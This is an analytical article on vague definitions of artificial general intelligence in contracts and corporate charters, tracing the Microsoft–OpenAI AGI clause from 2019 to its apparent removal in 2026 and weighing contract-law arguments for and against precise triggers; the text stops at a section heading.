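# Vague definitions of advanced AI in contracts, charters and safety frameworks

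## What the clauses are and what makes a term vague

Several of the largest agreements in the AI industry have made money or legal rights depend on the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), which loosely means software that can match or surpass people at intellectual work in general. Companies have put the term into investment contracts, founding documents and policy statements, although there is no agreed test for AGI.

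The best-known case began in July 2019, when Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI, a San Francisco developer controlled by a nonprofit. OpenAI (2019) said it needed a lot of capital for computing power and that, rather than build a product, it would license "some of our pre-AGI technologies", with Microsoft as its preferred partner for selling them. Microsoft was buying into the technology that came before AGI, and AGI itself would stay with OpenAI. The 36-page contract remained private until 2026, when it became an exhibit in OpenAI co-founder Elon Musk's lawsuit against the company. It defines AGI as "a highly autonomous system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work", according to *Microsoft and OpenAI's definition of AGI was just revealed* (2026).

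The licence had an end point, but neither company had a way to measure whether it had been reached. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) wrote in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* that anyone signing an agreement that depends on knowing when AGI has arrived needs "something a little more concrete". Both companies signed anyway, and the arrangement lasted in some form until April 2026.

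### The four parts of a clause

A trigger is an event that starts or ends an obligation. A clause with a trigger has four parts: a definition of the event, someone who decides whether it has happened, a way to review that decision, and a consequence. Drafters can be exact about any one of these and loose about the others, so calling the whole AGI clause "vague" doesn't identify which parts are vague.

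The 2019 definition is loose, but OpenAI stated plainly who would apply it. Its website said, "The board determines when we've attained AGI," in a passage quoted in CryptoSlate's *AGI is excluded from IP licenses with Microsoft*. A system the board judged to be AGI would then fall outside Microsoft's licences and other commercial terms. People might have argued for years about whether the board was right, but they could hardly have disputed whether it had voted.

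The Decoder's *The true definition of AGI is maximum returns* relayed a report that the two companies later added a financial condition, which required the systems to generate returns of around $100 billion or more for early investors. An accountant can check returns against that figure, but it doesn't determine who calculates them or what happens if the other side's accountant disagrees.

A requirement for outside review became public with the agreement of October 2025. According to OpenAI's (2025) summary, an independent expert panel would verify any declaration of AGI that OpenAI made. But OpenAI did not state in the announcement who would choose the experts, or whether they would judge afresh if AGI had been reached or only decide whether OpenAI's answer was reasonable.

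The consequences in the same agreement range from exact to loose. Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods would last until the panel verified AGI or through 2030, whichever came first. Its rights to models and products would run through 2032 and include models built after AGI, "with appropriate safety guardrails". The word "appropriate" is open to interpretation in a way that the dates are not. The 2030 date also limited how long the two companies could fight over research rights because of the unclear meaning of "AGI".

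### Vague, ambiguous, incomplete, discretionary

People use "vague" for several different defects, and the remedies differ.

A vague term, such as "AGI", has borderline cases that its wording does not settle. During the Musk trial in 2026, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, put progress towards AGI at 80 percent because the models were smart but "not fully connected to the world" (*Brockman says we are 80 percent of the way to AGI*, 2026). In September, at the launch of GPT-6 Astra, he told reporters that he personally believed OpenAI had reached AGI, but left users to decide whether Astra met the definition (Axios, *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*, 2026). A group that had tested Astra saw meaningful progress but declined to call it AGI, according to Information Age's *OpenAI says the AGI era is here, experts disagree*. Brockman and the testers could have agreed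 on everything Astra can and cannot do and still have disagreed about whether to call it AGI.

In *What "Vague" Means in the Context of Interpreting Contracts*, Ken Adams, who writes manuals on contract drafting, describes having slightly confused vagueness with dependence on context. He had treated a word as vague when its meaning depends on the circumstances, as "promptly" does. The philosopher Hrafn Asgeirsson pointed out to him that the two are separate. Even when the context is fixed, as in "tall for an eighteenth-century Frenchman", some Frenchmen will be borderline cases. Adams accepted this but kept his emphasis on context, because judges look at a finished set of facts and seldom struggle with borderline cases. For the same reason, he sets aside the old puzzle about how many grains of sand make a heap, since contract disputes aren't about gradual accumulations of small changes.

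For most contracts he is probably right. An AGI licence is an exception, because AI systems improve gradually, release by release, and somebody would have to decide which release is the first to fall outside the licence. By March 2025 OpenAI had moved away from drawing any such line, writing that the first AGI would be "just one point" in a series of increasingly useful systems. The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft call AGI pointless* sets that passage beside the contract. OpenAI's view may well describe the technology better, but it gives little help to anyone who needs a date.

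An ambiguous term can be read in two or more distinct ways. The standard example in contract law is "material". Adams (2023), in *The Word Material Is Ambiguous in Contracts*, shows that American courts have sometimes taken it to mean "more than trivial" and sometimes "serious enough to call off the deal". AGI had a similar problem from the start. When OpenAI announced the Microsoft investment, it described an AGI as a system that masters fields of study to the level of a world expert, and masters more of them than any one human could. A system that mastered many sciences but was very bad at sales, logistics and office administration might meet that description without meeting the one in the contract.

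Drafters can resolve an ambiguity by picking one reading, as the contract's drafters did, but this doesn't remove vagueness. Adams observes that any attempt to explain "material" will be vague too, and that the US Supreme Court's best-known test explains it with three more vague words, "substantial", "reasonable" and "significantly". The 2019 drafters similarly replaced "AGI" with the vague terms "highly", "most" and "economically valuable".

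An incomplete contract has no term for some situation that may arise. The October 2025 announcement sets out what follows once OpenAI declares AGI, but it has no rule for the case where OpenAI has built such a system and would rather not declare it. If the full contract also lacks such a rule, a more precise definition of AGI won't help, because there would still be no procedure for that case.

Courts fill gaps in contracts, and one recent experiment suggests that the rest of a contract can guide them better than scholars had assumed. *Generative Gap Filling* hid a negotiated term in real contracts and asked readers to predict it. Laypeople were right about half the time, twice the rate of chance, and law students and lawyers did slightly better. Large language models, given only the remaining text, were right nearly nine times in ten. But every hidden term had once existed, so the experiment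 did not test gaps where the parties never agreed on anything.

A discretionary term assigns the decision to someone. In June 2015, before OpenAI existed, Sam Altman proposed to Musk that a foundation should own the lab's technology and use it "for the good of the world". Where it wasn't obvious how to apply that, he wrote, "the 5 of us would decide" (the email is reproduced in The Verge's *All the evidence revealed so far in Musk v. Altman*, 2026). "For the good of the world" is very vague, but letting the five decide adds what economists call a control right, the right to decide what the document leaves open. With that right, the arrangement could have worked, at least for the five.

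### What precision costs, and what a court can see

Careful drafting costs money, and so does fighting over careless drafting. The difference is that the parties pay the first bill for certain and the second only if things go wrong. Write *c* for the extra cost of an exact term, *p* for the chance that the event comes up and the parties fall out over it, and *s* for what the exact term would save them in that fight. Exactness is then worth buying when

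*c* < *p* × *s*.

If, hypothetically, exact wording costs $1 million more and would save $50 million in a lawsuit, the parties should pay for it only if they think the chance of that lawsuit is above 2 percent. A company that thought AGI was decades away might reasonably have decided against it. It is also possible that nobody in 2019 knew how to write a good definition, however much the parties were willing to spend.

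This reasoning helps explain why very large commercial contracts are full of phrases like "best efforts" and "good faith". AEI's *Will AI agents make the perfect contract* describes work by the economists Corrao, Flynn and Sastry, who treat such contracts as something like a low-resolution image. The parties could specify more detail but often choose not to.

How much an exact term would save depends on what the parties can prove in court. Economists distinguish what the parties can observe from what they can verify, meaning prove to an outsider such as a judge. Suppose engineers at Microsoft and OpenAI had both worked with a new model for months and privately agreed that it did most jobs better than people do. Both companies would know the trigger had occurred, but proving it could be hard. Reuters' *OpenAI's AGI chase is a tricky mix of concept and contract* notes that it may be impossible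 to measure a system's performance at a job without putting it to work in that job, that law or ethics may slow this down, and that the economic value of many jobs is hard to define. The same commentary contrasts this with two triggers from other industries, both of which an outsider can easily check. Some catastrophe bonds, which pass the risk of disasters to investors, now pay out based on the wind speed at a named location. In biotech mergers, extra payments often depend on whether the US Food and Drug Administration has approved a drug by a set date.

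Parties who can't verify the thing they care about may settle for a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for it. The October 2025 agreement uses computing power this way. If Microsoft used OpenAI's intellectual property to develop AGI before any declaration of AGI, the models would be subject to limits on computing power, which outsiders can measure far more easily than intelligence.

That limit is also an example of a rule. Drafters settle a rule's content in advance, as with a speed limit. A standard, such as a duty to drive at a reasonable speed, leaves someone to work out the content later, once the facts are known. Rules take more work to write and less to apply, but they make predictable mistakes. For example, a cap on computing power will catch a huge model with mediocre abilities and miss a small, very capable one. A standard can avoid both mistakes, but nobody can be sure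 how it applies to them until someone decides.

Some vague standards are more uncertain than others. Adams distinguishes "free-floating" vagueness, as in "substantial" or "major", from the kind that ties importance to a change in somebody's incentives. Witnesses can help establish whether a problem would make a reasonable buyer abandon the deal, whereas anyone deciding whether it is "major" can only guess. "Most economically valuable work" looks free-floating, because neither company would necessarily behave differently when a system passes from slightly less than most to slightly more.

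### Who can enforce the words

The definition in the 2019 contract was copied almost word for word from OpenAI's Charter of April 2018, a statement of principles that no other party signed. Including it in the contract gave Microsoft a legal interest in what it meant.

A bilateral contract is the clearest case for enforcement, because either party can sue the other on it, though outsiders ordinarily can't. The parties can also rewrite it whenever they both agree. Microsoft and OpenAI did so in April 2026, when they made the remaining revenue payments "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", in the wording Willison quotes.

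It is harder to say who has standing to complain about corporate charters and mission statements. OpenAI's corporate charter, in the legal sense, is its articles of incorporation, not the document it calls its Charter. The articles give the company's purpose as ensuring that AGI "benefits all of humanity". According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, the nonprofit, now the OpenAI Foundation, appoints the operating company's directors and can replace them at any time. The company spent nearly a year in talks with the attorneys general of California and Delaware before it reorganised in 2025. Investors had much weaker grounds for complaint. OpenAI's 2018 term sheet, another of the exhibits that The Verge lists, warned them that the board's duties ran exclusively to the nonprofit and that it would be wise to think of their money "in the spirit of a donation".

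Musk, an actual donor, argued instead that his $38 million in early gifts had created a charitable trust, which OpenAI breached by pursuing profit, according to Bloomberg Government's *Musk, Altman Make Final Pitches to Jury in Battle Over OpenAI*. The judge limited the trial to that question and barred both sides from going into detail on the risks of AGI. The Information remarked that the subject was always present in the courtroom but not directly discussed. A court can therefore hear a case about an AGI mission without anyone having to decide what AGI is.

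Safety frameworks are even weaker as legal instruments. A safety framework is a developer's own published policy on which model capabilities call for which safeguards. Under OpenAI's framework, a model reaches the "critical" threshold for hacking ability if it can potentially find and exploit unknown flaws across well-protected systems without step-by-step human guidance. Axios reported that OpenAI decided Astra had reached this threshold and slowed its release to add safety testing. But no other party signed the framework, so nobody outside the company has a contractual right to enforce its terms unless a statute or separate contract adopts them.

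By September 2026, "AGI" was once again a term for OpenAI's mission. When reporters asked whether the company was formally declaring AGI, Brockman said the term no longer had a contractual trigger attached and called it a "mission concept or spiritual concept", according to an account that the technology writer M.G. Siegler quotes.

Commentators disagree about why well-advised companies accept such wording, and whether they should. One view is that vague terms save both sides money, because drafting exact terms for a remote event costs more than it is likely to return. A more suspicious view is that vague terms favour whoever has the right to decide whether the definition has been met. Others read the definitions as statements of mission, which companies follow to protect their reputations and which were never meant for a judge to apply. A fourth group would replace the definitions with triggers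 that an outsider can measure, and accept that the measure will sometimes be wrong.

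## The Microsoft–OpenAI AGI clause, 2019 to 2026

Very few people outside the two companies have read every version of the AGI clause. OpenAI published the definition it started from, and a lawsuit brought the 2019 contract into the open. What outsiders know of the 2023 version comes from reporters, who described documents that OpenAI had given to its investors. For the changes of October 2025 and April 2026 there are only summaries, which the companies wrote themselves. Pieced together, the history looks like this:

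| Version | Definition of AGI | Who decides | What follows from AGI | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Charter, April 2018 | "Highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work" | Nobody named | No licence or payment depends on it | Published text |
| Investment agreement, July 2019 | Nearly the same words, but about a single system | OpenAI's board | AGI falls outside Microsoft's licence | Trial exhibit for the definition; OpenAI's website for the rest |
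| GPT-3 licence, September 2020 | No new definition known | OpenAI's board | No change known | Trial exhibits |
| Investment agreement, 2023 | As before, plus the ability to generate about $100 billion for early investors | OpenAI's board, perhaps with less freedom | Microsoft loses access to AGI, by most accounts | Press reports |
| Agreement of October 2025 | Unpublished | OpenAI declares, an expert panel verifies | Exclusivity, revenue share and research rights end; the licence to models and products continues | Company summary |
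| Amendment of April 2026 | None mentioned | Nobody | Nothing mentioned | Company summary |

### The Charter's wording becomes a contract term

The Charter, dated 9 April 2018 in The Verge's list of trial exhibits, refers to "systems" that outperform humans, while the contract of the following year refers to "a highly autonomous system". The change from plural to singular may be only grammatical, but it could have mattered. If OpenAI had one system that was better than people at programming, another that was better at legal work, and so on until they covered most of the economy, the systems together might meet the Charter's definition without any one of them meeting the contract's. On that reading, Microsoft would have kept its licence to all of them.

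Fortune (2019) gave another description of AGI, reporting that the partnership would focus on getting computers to learn new skills and complete varied tasks "like humans can". A system that only matched human ability would fit that description, but the contract required one that exceeded it.

Before Microsoft invested, OpenAI warned investors in an August 2018 term sheet that it might be "difficult to know what role money will play in a post-AGI world". OpenAI also reserved the right to reinvest all of its cash and never make a profit. In 2019 it set up a "capped-profit" company beneath the nonprofit to take investors' money while limiting their returns. Microsoft invested $1 billion, with an option to invest a second billion, and received exclusive cloud computing rights and a commercial licence. GeekWire reported these details after reviewing more than 200 documents, many of them newly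 released in the Musk lawsuit.

It is less certain who had the power under the 2019 contract to decide whether AGI had been reached. The news item that revealed the definition, *Microsoft and OpenAI's definition of AGI was just revealed*, quotes no passage on this. The evidence that the board decided comes from OpenAI's website, as quoted by CryptoSlate, and from later news reports. In September 2025, for example, the Jamaica Gleaner (2025) reported that OpenAI had given the decision to its nonprofit board and that Microsoft's terms "only apply to pre-AGI technology". OpenAI's description is not the contract itself, but the company would have taken a risk by publicly misdescribing an agreement that its largest investor could read.

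Microsoft doesn't seem to have worried much about the provision. According to The Information, its executives had few reservations in 2019 because people in the industry regarded AGI as a fantasy. The emails that GeekWire found fit this. Harry Shum, who led AI research at Microsoft, told colleagues around January 2018 that he had visited OpenAI the year before and found no sign of an imminent breakthrough. Amy Hood, the chief financial officer, noted in July 2019 that if OpenAI succeeded, Microsoft would make its real money from Azure, its cloud business, rather than from the capped return on its investment.

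The partnership agreement also gave Microsoft a veto, unrelated to AGI, over certain "Major Decisions", including changes to OpenAI's structure. These decisions needed the approval of a majority of the limited partners, weighted by how much they had contributed, and Microsoft had contributed 85 percent. For about five years, this veto had little to do with the OpenAI board's power to decide when AGI had arrived.

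### GPT-3 and an undisclosed investment

In September 2020 Microsoft took an exclusive licence to GPT-3, OpenAI's text-generating model. Musk complained publicly that OpenAI was "essentially captured by Microsoft". The following month Altman texted him that OpenAI had given Microsoft a copy of GPT-3 for its own products, but could still release its work itself and would keep selling access to the model through an interface for programmers (an API). The licence was exclusive in that no other company got a copy, but OpenAI could still compete with Microsoft for customers. Altman also wrote that he saw no way to keep up with Google's DeepMind "without many billions of dollars".

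The messages between the two men concern GPT-3 and don't discuss the definition of AGI. They had little reason to discuss it, because GPT-3 could write passable prose but hardly anyone would have argued that it outperformed people at most paid work. The licence therefore covered it under any reading of the definition. As far as the public record shows, the 2019 definition and the board's role carried over.

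Microsoft invested up to $2 billion more in March 2021. The companies kept that deal private until January 2023, when Microsoft revealed it as part of a larger announcement, so outsiders had no way to know whether the AGI terms changed in 2021. Microsoft invested another $10 billion that January. The three rounds add up to the $13 billion mentioned during testimony by Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, in the Musk trial. California Insider described the money as going into a series of intellectual property licensing agreements. That is a fair description of what Microsoft was buying, and a declaration of AGI would have put it at risk.

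### The $100 billion test

In December 2024 The Information reported that the 2023 agreement set a financial condition for AGI. In the passage Willison quotes, AGI would be achieved only when OpenAI had developed systems with "the ability to generate the maximum total profits" to which its earliest investors were entitled. Those profits were about $100 billion, according to OpenAI's documents for investors. According to The Decoder, the condition was added to the older definition, so a system would still have to outperform people at most valuable work.

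The figure reflects OpenAI's capped-profit structure. OpenAI had promised its early investors returns up to a limit, and those limits came to roughly $100 billion. (Hood had remarked in 2019 that the cap was larger than 90 percent of public companies and so not "terribly constraining".) The condition therefore protected Microsoft, because OpenAI could not take AGI out of the licence until it had technology capable of generating everything Microsoft and the other early investors were due. In a 2023 sketch, which Willison also quotes, the finance columnist Matt Levine imagined how this might end. OpenAI's board writes the investors a cheque for their capped return and goes back to running the company for humanity, and the investors have no legal recourse because "that is what they agreed to".

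The condition required the ability to generate profits, which made it less exact than the dollar figure suggests. Suppose a new model had earned $10 billion in its first year. Whether it was able to earn $100 billion would depend on how long customers kept buying it, what it cost to run, and how soon a competitor undercut it, none of which would be in the accounts. A test of actual profits would have been easy to apply but very hard to pass. The Decoder noted at the time that OpenAI was losing money and didn't expect its first annual profit until 2029. Microsoft's access ran only through 2030, so the clause would have mattered only if OpenAI earned $100 billion in about two years. A forecast of what a system could earn might have satisfied the condition much sooner.

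The words "only when" make the profits a necessary condition. If The Information reported the terms accurately, the board could no longer declare AGI under the contract merely because a model outperformed people at most jobs. But reports by The Information in mid-2025 and the Jamaica Gleaner that September still describe the decision as the board's. These accounts are compatible if the board kept the decision but had to apply a stricter definition. The reports don't show whether Microsoft had to consent, or whether it could have challenged the board's forecast of future profits.

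The reports also conflict about what Microsoft stood to lose. According to The Decoder, a source told The Information that Microsoft would get any technology OpenAI developed by 2030, whether or not it counted as AGI. The Information's later article said Microsoft would have access through 2030 unless the board cut it off by deciding that the AI could outsmart humans. The later version is more likely to be right. When OpenAI announced the October 2025 terms, it wrote that Microsoft's rights had been extended and "now" included models built after AGI. OpenAI would have had no reason to announce this as a change if Microsoft already had those rights.

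### The board that held the decision

In late 2023, the power to declare AGI lay with a board on which Microsoft had no seat. Microsoft had not chosen its members and could not vote them out. On 17 November, four directors fired Altman. Mira Murati, whom they had picked as interim chief executive, called Nadella and Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, 10 to 15 minutes before the board told Altman.

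Within days OpenAI had a new board, and this time Microsoft had some influence over who was on it. As Altman negotiated his return, he texted Nadella and Scott the names of possible directors. Nadella replied "No" to one, and Scott replied "Strong strong no" to another. GeekWire describes this as something close to a "shadow veto", though the messages come from a partial record that Musk's side selected to support his case. Bret Taylor and Larry Summers joined the board, and Adam D'Angelo, who had voted to fire Altman, stayed on. Microsoft still had no formal say in a declaration of AGI, but it had helped to keep some people it opposed off the board.

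### The dispute of 2025

On 27 December 2024 OpenAI announced that it would unwind its capped-profit structure. Doing so was one of the "Major Decisions" from 2019. Michael Wetter, a corporate development executive at Microsoft, later testified that Microsoft's approval rights covered converting OpenAI's for-profit arm into a public benefit corporation, a company with a stated public purpose alongside its duty to shareholders. OpenAI therefore needed Microsoft's consent to restructure, while Microsoft's licence still depended on what OpenAI's board might say about AGI.

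The Decoder, drawing on the same account that disclosed the $100 billion test, reported that both companies were already considering removing the clause as part of the restructuring. By mid-2025 The Information was describing the talks as a duel over AGI. Microsoft had by then been selling products built on OpenAI's models, such as its AI assistant Copilot, for about three years, so a provision that had seemed remote in 2019 now concerned technology that its customers used every day.

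On 11 September 2025, Microsoft and OpenAI signed a memorandum of understanding that gave them 45 days to finish the terms. In a joint statement on Microsoft's blog, the companies called the memorandum non-binding and said they were still working on "a definitive agreement". The board's power over AGI therefore formally remained in force during the final weeks of negotiation. OpenAI announced the definitive agreement on 28 October, two days after the deadline.

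### October 2025: a panel and several dates

Under the new agreement, Microsoft had much less to lose if OpenAI reached AGI. Its licence to models and products would run through 2032 either way, and Fortune (2025) put its 27 percent stake in the restructured company at around $135 billion. Four terms still depended on whether AGI had been reached: Microsoft's exclusivity, its share of OpenAI's revenue, its access to research methods, and the limits on its own attempts to build AGI with OpenAI's technology.

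OpenAI's summary uses different triggers for the four. Exclusivity, including Azure's exclusive right to offer OpenAI's models through an API, would last "until Artificial General Intelligence". The limits on Microsoft's own work applied "prior to AGI being declared". The revenue share would continue until the expert panel verified AGI. If OpenAI had declared AGI in January and the panel had agreed in June, the limits on Microsoft would have lifted in January and the revenue payments would have stopped in June. Exclusivity might have ended in either month, or before January, since on a literal reading it depended on AGI itself rather than a declaration. The full contract may well be more consistent than the announcement, but a dispute over those five months could have involved a lot of money.

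The revenue share is also the only payment for which the summary gives no final date. It would continue until the panel verified AGI, with payments spread over a longer period than before, and nothing in the announced terms would have stopped it if the panel never did so. Research rights would end in 2030 even if nobody declared AGI.

OpenAI defined "research IP" as the confidential methods used in developing models and systems, and gave models intended only for internal use or research as an example. It excluded model architecture, model weights (the learned numbers that make a model work) and the code for running and adapting models, among other things, and Microsoft kept its rights to these. How long Microsoft had access could therefore depend on whether a model was internal or a product. If OpenAI built AGI and sold it, Microsoft's rights would run through 2032, but if OpenAI kept the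 same system for its own researchers, those rights would end as soon as the panel verified it, or after 2030. Much would then depend on what counted as a model "intended" for internal use.

Before this agreement, Microsoft could not pursue AGI on its own until 2030, according to The Decoder. It could now do so alone or with other partners. The Decoder called the computing-power thresholds for models built with OpenAI's intellectual property "strict". But OpenAI, which didn't publish the numbers, described them as significantly larger than the systems used to train the leading models of the day. The thresholds would therefore have restricted Microsoft's next generation of models, or the one after that, more than anything it was likely to train in 2025.

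The summary gives neither Microsoft nor the experts a way to start verification. It also refers to a declaration by "OpenAI" without naming the nonprofit's board, which until then had the power to decide. After the restructuring, OpenAI included both a public benefit corporation and the nonprofit that controlled it, and the summary does not specify which of them could declare AGI.

The rest of the deal had little to do with AGI. OpenAI committed to buy another $250 billion of Azure services, and Microsoft gave up its right of first refusal to supply OpenAI's computing power. The deal also let OpenAI develop some products with other companies and publicly release the weights of models that met certain capability criteria. Microsoft's rights no longer covered any consumer hardware OpenAI might make.

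### An unchanged definition, then none

On 27 February 2026, OpenAI announced new funding and new partners, including Amazon, Microsoft's main rival in cloud computing. To reassure people that their own deal still held, OpenAI and Microsoft wrote in a joint statement the same day that "AGI definition and processes are unchanged" (OpenAI, 2026). They added that the revenue share had always included money from OpenAI's partnerships with other cloud providers, and that Azure would remain the exclusive host of "stateless" APIs, which handle each request without remembering earlier ones.

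Outsiders could not tell from this what the definition was, because the October summary doesn't contain one and the 2019 contract was not yet public. Even with access to that contract, it is hard to say whether the $100 billion condition was still in force. The figure came from the limits on early investors' returns, and OpenAI had just abolished the capped-profit structure. By October 2025, the companies had either rewritten the condition, dropped it, or kept a test that referred to limits that no longer existed. The February statement is consistent with all three.

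The definition stayed unchanged for two months, until OpenAI (2026) announced an amended agreement on 27 April 2026, the day the jury trial in Musk's lawsuit began. OpenAI would keep paying Microsoft the same percentage of its revenue through 2030, but up to a total cap, and the payments would be "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". Microsoft would stop paying OpenAI a revenue share. It kept its licence to OpenAI's models and products through 2032, but the licence was no longer exclusive. OpenAI could now sell all its products through any cloud provider, although they would still appear first on Azure unless Microsoft couldn't support them and chose not to.

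This tied the end of the revenue share to a date and a sum of money instead of an event that people could dispute. OpenAI gave up the possibility that a verified AGI would end its payments early, in return for a cap on the total and a final year, neither of which the October summary had offered. Exclusivity no longer needed a trigger because Microsoft had agreed to give it up immediately.

The announcement doesn't mention AGI, the expert panel, research rights or the computing-power thresholds. Willison inferred from its wording about technology progress that the clause no longer applied, adding "as far as I can tell". He noted that The Verge had reached the same view. The inference was reasonable for the payments, but the announcement left open whether a declaration of AGI could still end Microsoft's access to research methods before 2030. By April 2026 the clause had existed for almost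 seven years, and OpenAI had never publicly declared AGI under it.

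## The case that vague terms save both sides money

As far as the public record shows, neither Microsoft nor OpenAI ever asked a court what "AGI" meant. Defenders of vague drafting would expect this, because they think both companies could see in 2019 that the definition was loose and were better off with it than with any exact definition they could have written then.

Anyone who weighs the cost of careful drafting against the cost of a later dispute assumes that an exact term will work. Defenders of vague terms add that an exact term can turn out to be wrong, and that whoever decides later will usually know more than the drafters did.

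### Who chooses the test, and when

A judge can't tell by looking whether a machine is AGI, any more than a judge can tell by looking whether a salesman tried hard. Scott and Triantis (2006), in *Anticipating Litigation in Contract Design*, point out that courts rely on proxies even when a term is precise. If a contract requires a widget weighing ten pounds, the parties chose the proxy when they signed, and a court only has to decide whose evidence about the weight to believe. If it requires a widget of "merchantable quality", the parties will first argue about whether weight matters or something else does, such as colour, and a court will choose the proxy after something has gone wrong.

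Choosing a precise definition at the start costs money even if the definition is never used. In 2019, Microsoft and OpenAI might have had to agree on a list of jobs, a standard of performance for each, a rule for what counts as one system, and someone to run the tests. If AGI never arrived, or the companies parted before it did, that work would have been wasted. Parties who choose later pay to resolve only the situation that actually arises, and only if they fail to settle or renegotiate.

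Economists had long doubted that parties would sign terms that a court can't check. Oliver Hart, a leading theorist of incomplete contracts, gave his own book as an example. His royalties depended on sales because neither he nor Oxford University Press could have proved to a judge whether the book was good enough. Scott and Triantis reply that businesses sign such terms all the time. In a database of almost 25,000 contracts, 17 percent included a promise of "best efforts" and 53 percent used the word "reasonable". A court in a contract case also only has to decide which side's story is more likely, which is often much cheaper than finding out the truth.

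They illustrate this with a dispute about beer. The brewer Falstaff bought most of the distribution network of another brewer, Ballantine, and agreed to pay a royalty of 50 cents a barrel for six years and to use its "best efforts" to keep sales high. When the seller sued, the judge compared Falstaff's sales with those of Rheingold and Schaefer, two brewers of roughly similar size in the same sort of market. The parties hadn't needed to think of that comparison when they drafted the contract. It is harder to say what comparison a judge would have used to decide whether a system was AGI.

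### The sums

Some made-up numbers show how the trade-off works. Suppose a precise definition of AGI costs 20 to draft, in any unit of money, and has a 50 percent chance of being wrong. It might end the licence too early, or fail to end it when it should. Either mistake costs 100. The expected cost of the precise definition is then

20 + 0.5 × 100 = 70.

A vague definition costs only 2 to draft. If the companies fall out over it, the dispute costs 60, and there is a 30 percent chance that whoever decides it will get it wrong, again at a cost of 100. A dispute therefore costs 60 + 0.3 × 100 = 90 on average. If *p* is the chance of a dispute, the vague definition costs

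2 + 90*p*.

With a 20 percent chance of a dispute, the vague definition has an expected cost of 20, less than a third of the cost of a precise one. The two cost the same when *p* is about 76 percent, so on these numbers, the companies should choose the vague definition unless they think a dispute is more likely than that.

This comparison depends heavily on the 50 percent chance that the precise definition is wrong, which doesn't seem too pessimistic for 2019. Suppose the drafters had defined AGI as a system that could pass a bar exam, a medical licensing exam and a set of university entrance papers. A model might pass all of them and still be unable to do a lawyer's or a doctor's job. If the drafters could somehow have cut the chance of error to 10 percent, the precise definition would have cost 30 and been the better choice whenever the chance of a dispute was above about 31 percent.

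The example also overstates the cost of precise terms a little, because it counts the cost of a wrong definition in full even though the mistake may never matter if no system comes anywhere near AGI. Suppose instead that a wrong definition does harm only if the question comes up, and that this is as likely as a dispute would be under the vague definition. The precise definition then costs 20 + 50*p*, and the break-even point falls from 76 percent to 45 percent. At a 20 percent chance, the vague definition is still cheaper at 20, but the precise definition costs 30 instead of 70.

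Choi and Triantis (2010), in *Strategic Vagueness in Contract Design*, argue that savings on drafting can't fully explain why the largest deals contain vague terms. They examine the material adverse change (MAC) clause, which lets the buyer in a merger withdraw if the target company seriously deteriorates before the deal closes. Lawyers could easily replace "material" with a specific fall in share price or revenue, which a court could check at almost no cost. Yet companies spending billions of dollars mostly keep the vague word. Microsoft, which was investing $1 billion in OpenAI, could also have afforded a few more weeks of lawyers' time.

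The 20 in the example is therefore realistic only if most of it is the cost of reaching agreement. Choi and Triantis cite partners at the law firm Fried Frank, who wrote that merging companies expected negotiations over a figure, such as a 15 percent drop in quarterly earnings, to be difficult and perhaps to fail. They also quote the judge and legal scholar Richard Posner, who wrote that "deliberate ambiguity may be a necessary condition of making the contract". If Microsoft and OpenAI might have lost the whole partnership by arguing about AGI for two weeks, then leaving the term vague saved them much more than legal fees.

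### What hindsight is worth

Eastern Air Lines signed a long-term contract to buy jet fuel from Gulf Oil at a price tied to that of a particular type of crude oil, as listed in the trade publication Platts Oilgram. The term was precise and easy to check, but after the oil crisis of the 1970s, the listed price stopped following the market because of government regulation, and the court declined to pick a different index. Scott and Triantis suggest that the companies could have protected themselves by adding a few vague words, such as "any other appropriate index", to invite the court to find a replacement.

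Microsoft and OpenAI may have had a similar problem when OpenAI abolished the profit caps behind the reported $100 billion test.

Precise terms can also encourage people to work towards what is measured and neglect everything else. Baseball teams have statistics on almost everything a player does, but they seldom pay by the home run, because a player might then try to hit one when the team needs something else. Bonuses more often depend on broad judgements, such as whether the player is named the league's most valuable. Scott and Triantis argue that a vague contract term can work in the same way, because a party that doesn't know which proxy a court will pick may do best to concentrate on the contract's actual purpose.

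A licence that ended when a model passed ten named tests would have given OpenAI a reason to train for those tests, or to hold a model just below the pass mark, depending on which outcome paid better. "Most economically valuable work" is much harder to game. But that benefit depends on someone other than OpenAI deciding whether a model meets the standard, and in 2019 OpenAI's own board was to decide.

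A court's hindsight also helps some decisions more than others. Scott and Triantis think it is valuable when the uncertainty has cleared by the time a party has to act, because that party can then guess what a court would want. It can be a handicap when a party has to commit early. Microsoft invested its first billion in 2019, long before anyone could have predicted how a judge would read the definition in, say, 2028. In principle, Microsoft should have paid less for a licence that might end at an unpredictable time, but the discount was probably small, since its executives reportedly thought of AGI as a fantasy.

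### Deciding who has to prove it

Parties can leave a word vague and still settle who loses if nobody can work out what it means. In one case, a buyer ordered "chicken", accepted the delivery, and then sued because the seller had sent low-grade fowl instead of broilers. The court thought the word could cover either. It ruled for the seller because the buyer, as the party suing, had to prove the narrower meaning and failed to. If the buyer had refused the delivery and the seller had sued for the price, the same uncertainty might have defeated the seller.

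Scott and Triantis found contracts that assign this burden of proof deliberately. One company, DAOU Systems, agreed to cover its directors' and officers' legal liabilities if they had acted in "good faith", a very vague condition. But the agreement presumed good faith, and anyone who disagreed had to disprove it with "clear and convincing evidence", a higher standard than usual. Construction contracts often make the final payment depend on an architect's certificate, and in most of these the certificate stands unless someone shows fraud, bias or a mistake. Such terms make disputes cheaper or easier to predict, and Scott and Triantis expect companies that use them to leave more of their other terms vague.

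Microsoft and OpenAI could have done something similar without improving their definition. They could have agreed that every OpenAI model would count as pre-AGI technology unless OpenAI proved otherwise by clear and convincing evidence. "Most economically valuable work" would have stayed as vague, but Microsoft would have kept its licence to any borderline system. From what outsiders know, the 2019 arrangement seems to have put the burden of proof on Microsoft instead. Once OpenAI's board had determined that a system was AGI, Microsoft would presumably have had to prove in court that the board was wrong.

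The expert panel of October 2025 was closer to the architect than OpenAI's board was, since OpenAI had to convince outsiders before its revenue payments to Microsoft could stop. An architect has a reason to be fair to both builders and owners, because he hopes they will hire him again. OpenAI's board had little such reason to be fair to Microsoft.

### What a request for precision gives away

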